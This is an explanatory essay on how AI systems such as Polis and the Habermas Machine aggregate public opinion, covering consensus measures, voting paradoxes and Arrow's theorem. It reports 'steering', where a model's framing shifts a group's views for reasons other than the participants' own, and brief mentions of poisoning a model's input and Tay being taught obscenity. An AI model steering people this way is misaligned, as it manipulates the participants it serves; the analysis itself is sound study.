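# Whose preferences count when AI aggregates public opinion, and how a model's framing can create the appearance of consensus

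## How AI systems turn many opinions into one statement

AI-assisted opinion aggregation uses language models, AI systems that read and write text, to gather many people's views on a question and condense them into a short statement or summary. Public bodies could use it to analyse consultation responses. The British government runs around 600 public consultations a year, some of which draw more than 100,000 responses. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the government's own AI team, Incubator for AI, estimates that analysing the consultations takes hundreds of thousands of civil-service hours. In the United States, the Napolitan Institute, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, asked 2,409 people what freedom and equality mean today. They produced more than 1.6 million words, which AI software condensed during the conversation, according to Rasmussen's *A 21st Century Declaration of American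 Ideals* (Townhall, 2026).

Here, "the organiser" means whoever sets the question, recruits people, chooses the model and reports the result. "The participant pool" means the people whose opinions the organiser collects, as opposed to the wider public that the result is supposed to describe.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a city of half a million people is considering a congestion charge of £8 a day for driving into the centre. To find out what the public thinks, the council sets a question, recruits a pool of participants and collects their opinions. A language model then drafts one or more statements, an aggregation rule selects among them, and the council reports the result.

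The council chooses the wording of the question. "Should the city charge drivers £8 a day to enter the centre?" invites answers for and against. "How should the city reduce traffic in the centre?" allows answers such as cheaper buses and stricter parking, but assumes that traffic ought to fall. Organisers often supply some of the first answers too. On Polis, an open-source website where people vote on one another's statements, the organiser normally writes a starting set. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and found that organisers had prepared a median of 23 statements before anyone else voted. In the median conversation, these made up 17.6% of all statements by the end.

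Next the council must recruit participants. It can publish a link and take whoever responds, or draw a random sample and pay those who accept. Either way, it has to decide who has standing, meaning whose views enter the aggregate. Commuters from neighbouring towns would pay the charge but do not live in the city, so a council that recruits only residents excludes them. The Napolitan Institute recruited at least five people from each of the 435 congressional districts, which determines the pool's geographic spread but not who is chosen within each district. In the invented city, say, the council recruits 1,000 adult residents.

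The next step is measurement, in which the organiser elicits and records each person's view. A shopkeeper who writes "I could accept it if deliveries before seven were free" has given a conditional answer. An agree/disagree button turns that into a yes or a no, a five-point rating turns it into perhaps a 3, and only free text keeps the condition. In *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, Grossi (2026) divides this step into eliciting ideas and then eliciting attitudes towards them. The attitudes form a table with a row for each participant and a column for each idea. Most cells stay empty because nobody has time to read everything 1,000 people proposed.

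Somebody therefore has to decide which statements each participant sees, and here the software's developer decides more than the council does. Polis picks the next statement by a weighted random draw. Gelauff calculated from the source code that if two statements have ten votes each and separate the opinion groups equally well, one that everybody agreed with carries 121 times the weight of one that everybody disagreed with. A bug switched the weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. In conversations that stayed open to new statements, the median participant responded to about 15% of the statements available.

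Once the opinions are collected, the model drafts a group statement, which the organiser will present as the group's shared view. From the same 1,000 answers it could write "Residents support a charge, provided the money goes to public transport" or "Residents worry about the cost of a charge, though many would accept one that funds public transport." Both statements could be true, but they differ in framing, which is the selection, emphasis, order and wording of the opinions. The council chooses the model and writes its instructions, and the company that trained the model has influenced how it tends to phrase things, but the participants have no say in either. Steering occurs when the model shifts the group's outcome in a particular direction and the participants' own reasons do not explain the shift.

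When there are several drafts, an aggregation rule turns participants' ratings or rankings into one choice. Suppose draft A favours the charge as proposed, draft B a charge with exemptions, and draft C no charge. Of the 1,000 participants, 400 rank them A, B, C; 350 rank them C, B, A; and 250 put B first. A rule that counts first choices selects A, with 400. A rule that compares the drafts two at a time selects B, which beats A by 600 to 400 and C by 650 to 350. The result therefore depends on who chose the rule, whether that was the council or the developer whose default setting it accepted. Some systems use a digital stand-in, a model that predicts how a particular person would rank the drafts, and show participants only the winners.

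Finally, the council publishes the statement, either alone or with the number of participants who said they agreed with it and a description of who was asked. The software can constrain this step too. Reports on Polis conversations usually lead with the number of opinion groups, but the program chooses that number from a range of two to five, so the result is never a single group. The program also builds each grouping on the previous one as votes arrive. When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, his number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations. He does not claim that his numbers are better.

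The six steps can repeat. Grossi describes a loop in which participants see a summary of the discussion so far and respond with new ideas.

### The main kinds of system

Polis is the best-known platform where people vote on one another's statements. Its developers, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, describe in *Polis* (2021) how participants submit short statements and answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to those of others. The software then groups people who vote alike and lists the statements on which the groups agree or differ. *Toward building deliberative digital media* (Pentland and Tsai, 2024) links the lack of a reply button to the difficulty of starting a quarrel on the platform.

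An AI mediator is a language model that reads participants' opinions and drafts statements meant to express their common ground. The most prominent is the Habermas Machine. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this approach, which distills a single consensus statement, with Polis, which maps the disagreement. Some projects combine elements of both. In the Napolitan Institute's project, participants wrote freely and then voted on propositions that AI had generated from their responses, according to *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI*, an account by Jigsaw, the Google unit that built the platform.

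Tools for sorting consultation responses identify themes rather than look for agreement. The British government's Consult proposes a list of themes for each question, officials edit and approve the list, and a model then assigns each response to one or more themes. The output is a count of how often each theme came up. The government plans to introduce Consult across departments in 2027, according to the sign-up page for *Consult* (2026). Transport for London announced controlled trials of AI theme analysis from March 2026 in its *AI Public Disclosure Statement*.

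Accuracy figures for these tools may depend on whether reviewers see the tool's suggestions first. In a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers left Consult's sorting unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers gave identical answers for 65%. But all the reviewers began from the tool's suggestions, so the figures reflect how often people corrected it, not what they would have found unaided. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports both kinds of test for a similar tool. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed themes as well as wrong ones, the tool reached 0.93 when researchers amended its sorting and 0.75 when people had sorted the responses independently. The two tests used different consultations, which may explain part of the gap. Working alone, the tool found only about three quarters of the themes that human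 analysts had identified, so the department keeps human review of the themes.

Live facilitators take part in the conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) put groups of three into a five-minute text chat about dividing a donation among charities, with a model that summarised the discussion or stepped in when it drifted or ended too soon. Other experiments give the group a problem with a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups chose the correct candidate with a facilitator that worked at the level of the whole group, compared with 15 of 46 without a facilitator. Whether to introduce a congestion charge has no right answer of that sort, so a facilitator's success is usually judged by whether the group reaches consensus.

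### Four meanings of consensus

Consensus is broad agreement on a statement, but there are several ways to test for it. What it means for a voting rule to find common ground is "not well-defined", as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, remark. Four meanings recur:

- Unanimity: every participant agrees with the statement.
- High average endorsement: the mean rating is above some threshold, whoever the dissenters are.
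- Support across opposed groups: people on each side of a divide tend to agree. Under this test, as Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus* explains, each group has equal weight regardless of its size.
- Absence of objection: nobody is so opposed as to block the statement. Activist groups and co-operatives often work this way, looking for a proposal that everyone supports "or at least can live with", in the words of Seeds for Change's *Short guide to consensus decision making*.

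An example with ten people is enough to show how these differ. Seven live in the centre of the invented city and three drive in for work. They rate four statements from 5 to 1, where 5 is strong agreement, 4 is agreement, 3 is neither agreement nor disagreement, 2 is disagreement that the person can live with, and 1 is an objection. An average of 4 or more counts as high, and a group supports a statement when most of its members rate it 4 or 5.

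| Statement | Seven residents | Three drivers | Average | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the charge next year and spend the money on buses | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4, 1, 1 | 4.1 | High average only |
| Start the charge, but exempt vans used for work | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 4, 4, 2 | 3.3 | Support across groups only |
| Wait a year before deciding | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 2.7 | Absence of objection only |
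| The city should do something about traffic in the centre | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | All four |

Depending on the test, the same ten people have reached a consensus on starting the charge, starting it with an exemption, or waiting. Any statement that passes the unanimity test, as defined here, also passes the other three, but the only statement that passes it leaves open whether to start the charge. Two drivers object to the first statement, which an average of 4.1 does not show. They hold a minority opinion, meaning one that few people in the pool share, whether or not its holders belong to a social minority.

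Support across groups also depends on how people are grouped. If the ten people are divided by age into two groups of five, the first statement passes the cross-group test whatever their ages, because only two people reject it and so at least three in each group agree. Polis groups people by how they vote rather than by age or where they live, so the method of grouping is part of the test.

The same differences appear in real projects. To enter the Napolitan Institute's declaration, a statement needed approval from participants representing at least two thirds of the congressional districts, or 290 of them. If approval from three of five participants was enough to count a district, 870 people spread evenly across 290 districts, about 36% of the pool, could in principle have passed a statement. Such an even spread is unlikely, but it shows how much a rule that counts districts can differ from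 one that counts people. Power 107's *AI polling* reports Rasmussen as saying that only one ideal had no district opposed to it, a line borrowed from Martin Luther King about judging people by their character. The other statements met the two-thirds rule but would have failed a rule requiring that no district object.

Some experiments measure consensus without a statement. Parisi and colleagues asked each member of a group to divide a budget among three charities, before and after a discussion. They scored how close the three divisions were using Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected by chance. A rise in this score means that people's allocations moved closer together. A high rating for a model-written text is also called consensus, but it is a different finding.

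### Three positions

Researchers disagree about whether procedures of this kind can fairly represent what people want. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI mediation is a fair way to find agreement among more people than human facilitators could handle, so long as it supports human judgement and does not replace it. Others hold that no such procedure is neutral, because somebody must first decide whose opinions count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A third view is that formal rules of representation can restrain both the organiser and the model. Chooi and colleagues, for example, propose giving every minority veto power in proportion to its size.

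## The case for AI mediation as a fair way to find agreement

Supporters of AI mediation begin with the shortcomings of existing ways to deliberate. A citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue and make recommendations, typically has 50 to 200 members. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after they discuss an issue, reach a few hundred at most. Enríquez and colleagues point out that trained facilitators, careful sampling and payments to participants make such events expensive. Town hall meetings cost less but favour people with free time, confidence and practice at speaking, and leave out many shift workers, working parents and people who are not fluent in the language.

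Consultation can also be very slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes how the United States took 20 years to revise its rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients, experts and advocates took part in many rounds of consultation, and doctors and patient groups praised the resulting formula.

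### The trilemma

The essay builds on political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma". Democracies aim for political equality (everyone's view counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through), but pursuing any two tends to undermine the third. If the council in the invented city held a referendum on its congestion charge, everyone could vote on equal terms, but nobody would have to consider anyone else's reasons. An online forum would be open to all and allow argument, but a well-organised drivers' lobby could post more than everyone else. An assembly of 100 residents could discuss the charge in depth and on equal terms, but it would leave out the other 499,900.

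Christopher Summerfield of the University of Oxford, a co-author of the essay, points out in The Naked Scientists' *AI can help us find common ground* (2024) that only so many people fit around a table and only one of them can talk at a time. A language model can take in everyone's written opinions at once, and Summerfield says he and his colleagues trained theirs to give each participant equal weight.

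Enríquez and colleagues make a broader case, based on three jobs in which each extra participant costs little once the software exists: prompting people to reflect, grouping and summarising thousands of contributions, and moderating the discussion so that it stays civil and nobody dominates. There is some evidence of savings on the second job. An AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 public consultation in Cambridge, England, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026).

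Models might also help people excluded by official language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, a European project to make official texts easier for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. The project found that between 92% and 96% of the sentences it assessed from European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. A model can rewrite such sentences and help people turn a personal story into the kind of argument officials expect.

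### A forerunner from 2022

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, first tried a system of this kind in a study by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them into 746 small groups. Participants wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted statements for each group, and the members rated them for agreement and quality. The researchers used these ratings to train a second model to predict, from a person's written opinion, how much that person would agree with a statement. The finished system wrote 16 drafts, predicted each member's agreement with each draft, and chose the one with the best score for the group.

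That score depends on how the system combines the predictions. Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W = [ (u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the n participants' predicted agreement ratings, W is the group's score, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the people who agree least. At α = 0, W is the ordinary average of the ratings. As α grows, W approaches the lowest rating. At α = 1, the formula does not work as written, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the ratings) replaces it.

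Suppose the predicted ratings from five people are 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 for draft A, and 5 from everyone for draft B. A wins if the drafts are ranked by average rating (5.8 to 5), but B wins if they are ranked by geometric mean (5 to 4.7) or by the least satisfied person's rating (5 to 1). In the experiment, however, the choice of formula made no reliable difference to the average rating or the lowest one. Bakker and colleagues suggest that the drafts with the best average already pleased dissenters more than the alternatives did. Also, in about half the rounds, everyone had started on the same side of the question, so the choice of formula mattered less.

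More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those the same language model wrote from a prompt alone. Each participant's favourite statement also beat their favourite opinion from another group member 65% of the time, though this is a weak comparison because none of those opinions was written to speak for the group. In a better test, the researchers secretly left out some people's opinions. Those people agreed with the resulting statement less than the others did, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements' appeal therefore came partly from what the group's members had written, not only from good prose.

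### How the Habermas Machine works

That system's successor, the Habermas Machine, is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in 2023 with versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the results no longer measure what current AI can write, but the argument about AI mediation still centres on them.

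Participants in the experiments never spoke to one another. Each dealt privately with the mediator, an arrangement known as caucus mediation, and knew that an algorithm was writing the statements. A round on one question took about 15 minutes and went as follows:

1. Each member of a group of about five spent five minutes writing a private opinion, on average 65 words long. They had already rated how far they agreed with a position on the question, such as "We should lower the voting age to 16".
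2. A generative model wrote 16 candidate statements. The researchers had fine-tuned it, meaning that they had trained it further, on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A smaller "personalised reward model" predicted how each person would rank the 16 candidates, based on what that person had written.
4. The system held a simulated election with these predicted rankings and kept the winner. It repeated the process to produce several winners, usually four.
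5. The participants rated and ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selected one.
6. Each participant privately wrote a critique of the selected statement. The system used the critiques, together with the original opinions and the statement, to produce revised versions, which the participants ranked again.
7. The participants chose between the winning initial statement and the winning revised one.

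After three such rounds, everyone rated the original positions again, so the researchers could see whether opinions had moved.

The reward model learned from pairs of statements that earlier participants had ranked. It gives every statement a score for each person. If two statements' scores differ by d, the predicted chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by 1.

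The elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it uses the strongest chain of victories to pick a winner. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues wanted a rule with "independence of clones", because a model that writes 16 drafts may write nearly the same one several times. Suppose three of five participants want the congestion charge with exemptions and two want no charge. The model writes three near-identical drafts for exemptions and one against the charge. If people could vote only for their favourite, the three who want exemptions might each pick a different version, and the draft against the charge would win with two votes. In paired comparisons, every exemption draft beats it by three to two, so one of them wins. The copies don't give exemptions an unfair advantage either, since a single exemption draft would also have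 won.

A voting rule can select only from the drafts the model wrote. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues, the system removed exact duplicates but had no mechanism to ensure that the drafts covered the range of opinion in the group. The model can also add ideas that no participant suggested. The explainer *habermas machine* describes a round on compulsory voting in which the winning statement included one such idea, that the government invest in raising turnout without coercion. Four of the five participants ended up against fines for not voting, and one still disagreed.

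Counting each predicted ranking once is fair only if the predictions are about equally accurate for everyone. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express themselves. Bakker and colleagues also worried that if people mistake polish for agreement, confident writers could gain the influence that confident speakers have in a meeting. The participants' own votes on the shortlist are only a partial safeguard, because the predictions have already eliminated most of the drafts. The essay therefore suggests showing people their predicted preferences and letting them correct errors.

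### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six, 439 participants in all, and picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. The mediators were trained to write a group statement and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. Participants saw one statement by the machine and one by the human, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

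The difference is statistically clear but narrow. The figure of 5,734 participants in the abstract's sentence about this preference is the total for all the experiments. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after adjustment for length. The human mediators were not professionals, and their half of the experiment had no critique round, so the comparison covers only first drafts.

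A further 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, also judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and more logical, and thought they captured the majority's view better and sounded less like the writer's own opinion. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The paper's summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, which is more than these ratings support. The ratings suggest that readers were less likely to suspect the machine of pushing its own opinion, which is only one part of fairness.

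Tessler, Bakker and colleagues see the main benefit of AI mediation as speed and scale rather than better writing, since the machine produced a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes. If the machine's statements are about as fair as a layperson's, that may be enough for a council that could never afford thousands of mediators.

Participants' critiques improved the statements. In three groups totalling 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have favoured the revision because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the new statements came from a version of the machine that was not given them. Participants ranked the statements that drew on the critiques higher, even after the researchers accounted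 for length. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that people's contributions affected the outcome.

### How opinions moved

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues measured agreement on the issue itself by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of the question from the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 80 minus 20, or 60 points. After using the machine, groups in the three main sets of participants scored between 6 and 9 points higher on average. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

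Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups moved no closer together. This suggests that mediation helped groups converge in a way that exposure to other views did not, although these participants also had no critique round. The mediator may not have to be an AI, since an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the group had preferred the human mediator's statement.

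Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. Among rounds that began with some disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. The researchers measured how much weight the machine's statements gave to each side, to check whether it was just writing what most people already thought.

The researchers used a model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. For each question, they drew a line between a "yes" text and a "no" text and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated the mixture of majority and minority opinions that would produce each statement's position. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions received a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36.

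If the majority's opinions sit at 0.8 on a line from 0 to 1 and the minority's at 0.2, that change moves the statement from about 0.63 to 0.58. The minority gets slightly more than its proportional share, but the statement stays closer to the majority. The measure is also crude, since positions on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in how people rated their own views. They also show which side a text favours but not whose reasons it includes. A statement could move towards the drivers who oppose the congestion charge without mentioning why they oppose it.

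The researchers found no relationship between how many majority-leaning statements people saw and how far they moved towards the majority. They concluded that the content of the statements changed people's minds, not the number that favoured one side. Participants reported less movement than one might infer from the group scores. They said their view had not changed in 60.3% of cases, and that it had moved closer to the group's in 30.1%.

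### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of the 5,734 participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, so Sharoff is mistaken in describing all of them as a representative sample. Only one experiment used a sample designed to reflect the population. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits citizens' assemblies by lottery, found 200 people for it who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

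The main results held up, with high endorsement of the group statements and a similar rise in agreement within groups. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether the groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
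| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strongest for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three issues. Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant.

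On asylum, a minority supported easier entry before the discussions and a narrow majority did afterwards. This shift is what deliberation is supposed to produce if participants persuaded one another through the statements, but it is steering if the model's own leanings moved them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested for steering by calculating how often each group's statements fell on the "agree" side of its members' opinions, then checking whether groups with more such statements moved further towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and they concluded that bias in the model did not explain the shifts.

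That counts against a simple kind of steering, but it doesn't rule steering out. A sample of 200 could be too small to detect a modest effect. The test also measures only which side a statement leans towards, so it would miss wording that made one side sound more reasonable without changing the statement's position on the line. All the groups used the machine, so they couldn't be compared with an unmediated group discussing the same nine questions.

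### From five people to a city

The experiments used groups of about five, so the promise of wide participation remains largely untested. Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose mediating larger groups in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would look for common ground at each table. It would then combine the tables' statements ten at a time, and combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the statement at each stage, which would be easier than checking one text against 1,000 opinions.

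Working in stages could also lose opinions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents are carers who need to drive into the centre at short notice, and each sits at a different table, outnumbered nine to one. If the tables' statements leave out the carers' concern, it will never reach the later stages. Tessler, Evans and colleagues raise a different problem, that a system designed to win endorsement from a very large group may produce short, bland statements.

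A faster mediator does not give participants more time. *Habermolt* points out that they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which is one reason some researchers propose digital stand-ins. AI mediation may also put some people off taking part. Sharoff describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany in which respondents were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, a cheaper process could attract more people and still represent the public less well.

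The machine's designers make modest claims about how deeply it helps people deliberate. The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025) reports that Tessler called the method "minimally deliberative" when an audience member asked whether it helps people reason together or just combines what they already think. Summerfield says it will never replace meeting in person, where people can develop empathy for one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises some critics' objections to making consensus the goal of deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues respond that a group statement can record a range of opinions and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

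In a London trial, more than 1,200 residents of the borough of Camden answered a question about social care, and 41 of them, chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, then discussed the subject over three online sessions. The wider public was then asked to comment on their ideas. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that runs the trial, reports that seeing one another on video helped participants build relationships. Participants don't see one another in the Habermas Machine's private exchanges.

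Enríquez and colleagues would also limit what the AI may write. Their principles require it to preserve people's freedom to reach their own conclusions, encourage respect, give everyone an equal chance to contribute, and support active citizenship without replacing it. They approve of AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written themselves, but warn that AI that generates consensus statements may replace deliberation. Polis fits this standard fairly easily because people write the statements. The Habermas Machine is a harder case because a model writes every statement, though participants judge and criticise them.

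## The case that no procedure gives a neutral view of the public

Even if participants wrote every statement themselves, the council's consultation would not be neutral, because the council would still have decided whose statements to collect, how people could respond and which rule would pick the winner. Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that such decisions mean there is no single view of society for an AI system to discover.

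In a paper accepted by a journal in 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, criticises proposals for AI systems that act on the combined moral views of society. Some supporters thought it unfair for programmers to impose their own values on everyone. Others hoped that programmers could avoid ethics by leaving it to the public. Baum was not writing about consultations, but his criticism applies equally to a council that expects to learn from an AI mediator what residents want.

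### Three decisions that come first

Designers have to settle standing, measurement and aggregation before the system can start. To illustrate standing, Baum imagines a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. The passengers benefit from speed, but almost everyone else benefits if the car uses less energy, so a car that learns only from its passengers may drive faster than the wider public would like. In the invented city, the pool of 1,000 adult residents leaves out children who walk to school beside the busiest roads. Elections also leave out children, although about a quarter of the world's population is under 15.

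The method of measurement matters because people don't have one consistent set of views. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, meaning the future matters more than the present, to infinity, meaning it doesn't matter at all. The studies covered different things, such as money and health, but he attributes much of the spread to differences in method. Different methods can also give conflicting results for the same person. An environmentalist who drives fast will seem to favour speed if a system records her driving, but saving energy if it asks how she ought to drive.

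Some researchers would prefer to measure what people would want after careful reflection. Someone must then decide whether people reflect alone or in a group, and for how long. The Habermas Machine involves such a choice, since it records people's views again after they have read and criticised its statements.

Counting votes equally can leave a minority permanently outvoted, but weighting votes by strength of feeling requires a way to compare one person's feelings with another's. Some people refuse to trade off certain values. If one resident thinks polluting the air is always wrong and another thinks driving is an absolute right, any limit on the strength of their views misrepresents both. A system can also acquire an aggregation rule by accident. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so a vocal minority had the most influence and taught it to be obscene.

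Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs a rule about whose answers count before it can ask the public who should count. Baum compares this to deciding who gets to vote on who gets to vote. Women in the United States, for example, first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A more capable model would not solve the problem, since intelligence doesn't settle who ought to have a say.

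Somebody must therefore make a first choice, but first choices need not all be equally arbitrary. The council could defend giving commuters standing by pointing out that they would pay the charge. Baum accepts that consulting society can limit how much designers impose their own views, and that the aggregation rule makes no difference when everyone agrees.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

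Even when the pool and everyone's rankings are fixed, majority voting may not produce a clear winner. Baum illustrates this with a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose three members of a city panel rank three policies: the congestion charge, a levy on workplace parking, and new bus lanes in place of car lanes.

| Panel member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
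|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Charge | Levy | Bus lanes |
| Ben | Levy | Bus lanes | Charge |
| Carol | Bus lanes | Charge | Levy |

Asha and Carol prefer the charge to the levy, so the charge wins by two votes to one. By the same margin, the levy beats the bus lanes because Asha and Ben prefer it, and the bus lanes beat the charge because Ben and Carol prefer them. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle.

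Suppose the chair holds a vote between two of the policies, then a second vote between the winner and the third. If everyone votes according to their ranking, the chair can choose the result by deciding which two policies go first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge or levy | Charge | Charge or bus lanes | Bus lanes |
| Levy or bus lanes | Levy | Levy or charge | Charge |
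| Bus lanes or charge | Bus lanes | Bus lanes or levy | Levy |

The policy that the chair holds back for the second vote always wins. The same happens with 999 participants if a third of them hold each ranking, and each winner then has a two-thirds majority. The council could truthfully announce that 666 of 999 people prefer bus lanes to the charge, without mentioning that 666 also prefer the levy to bus lanes.

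A fixed rule would take this power from the chair but would not remove the cycle. Even the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would need a tie-break here, because all three victories are equally strong. Another solution is to consider how strongly people feel. If Asha and Ben only slightly prefer the levy to bus lanes and Carol cares a great deal about bus lanes, bus lanes may be the best choice. As Baum points out, this makes measurement harder, because one person's "strongly agree" has to mean the same as another's.

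Majority preferences cannot form a cycle when the options fit on a single line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The three drafts in the earlier example met this condition because they ran from a full charge, through a charge with exemptions, to no charge, and nobody ranked the middle draft last. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no such line exists for Condorcet's example. Cycles seem to be rare in real elections, but they are harder to rule out when an AI mediator's drafts differ in several ways at once, such as who pays, what the money funds and when the charge begins.

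### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a more general result about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists his conditions, which in plain words are:

- The rule works whatever rankings people hold.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
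- No one person's preferences always determine the group's.
- The group's ranking of A against B depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when at least two people rank three or more options.

Common voting rules usually break the last condition. In the earlier example, counting only first choices put the full charge ahead of the version with exemptions, by 400 to 250. Now suppose the 350 participants who put no charge first move it to the bottom of their rankings. They still prefer exemptions to the full charge, so exemptions now have 600 first choices and win. The group has reversed its ranking of the two drafts, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

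An organiser who combines rankings of several drafts must therefore give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and the rankings can't determine which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* adds that no single voting method seems best in all situations.

The theorem doesn't show that every result is meaningless or that all rules are equally bad. It doesn't apply to a simple majority vote between two options, and majority voting can also escape it when the options fit along a line. Rules that average people's ratings fall outside it too, but they assume that the ratings are comparable. The theorem also has no bearing on who joins the pool or how a model words its drafts. It is therefore a poor reason to dismiss AI summaries in general, but a better model could not overcome it, because it limits the rules themselves.

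### Choosing a procedure for its result

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer acts in good faith. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) considers what happens when that assumption fails. He defines manipulation as any action that changes society's aggregate values in a way that suits the person taking it. This can include teaching ethics, so manipulation in this sense is not always wrong.

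All three decisions can be manipulated. Designers can give standing only to their allies, which the council might do by recruiting through a cycling club. They can ask loaded questions or gerrymander, for example by counting the results district by district and drawing the boundaries to suit themselves. People can also manipulate the result without changing the design. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everyone who disagrees with them, and a system that follows the values of everyone alive then adopts the killer's values. Milder methods include telling opponents the wrong day to vote and feeding a model text that makes it misread its input.

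Manipulation may be hardest to detect when someone chooses a defensible method because it gives the result they want. The council could try three respectable voting rules on a pilot group, see which one favours the charge, and then defend that rule on principle. Baum compares such biased systems to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate. His evidence comes mostly from elections and political history, because AI systems that aggregate society's values were rare when he wrote and were used mainly for research.

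He concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging manipulation. Society's aggregate values can't provide it, since a successful manipulation would change those too. He suggests, among other options, a hybrid in which the public's views guide the system only as far as an independent standard allows.

### Counting people and weighing reasons

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements, from moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision.

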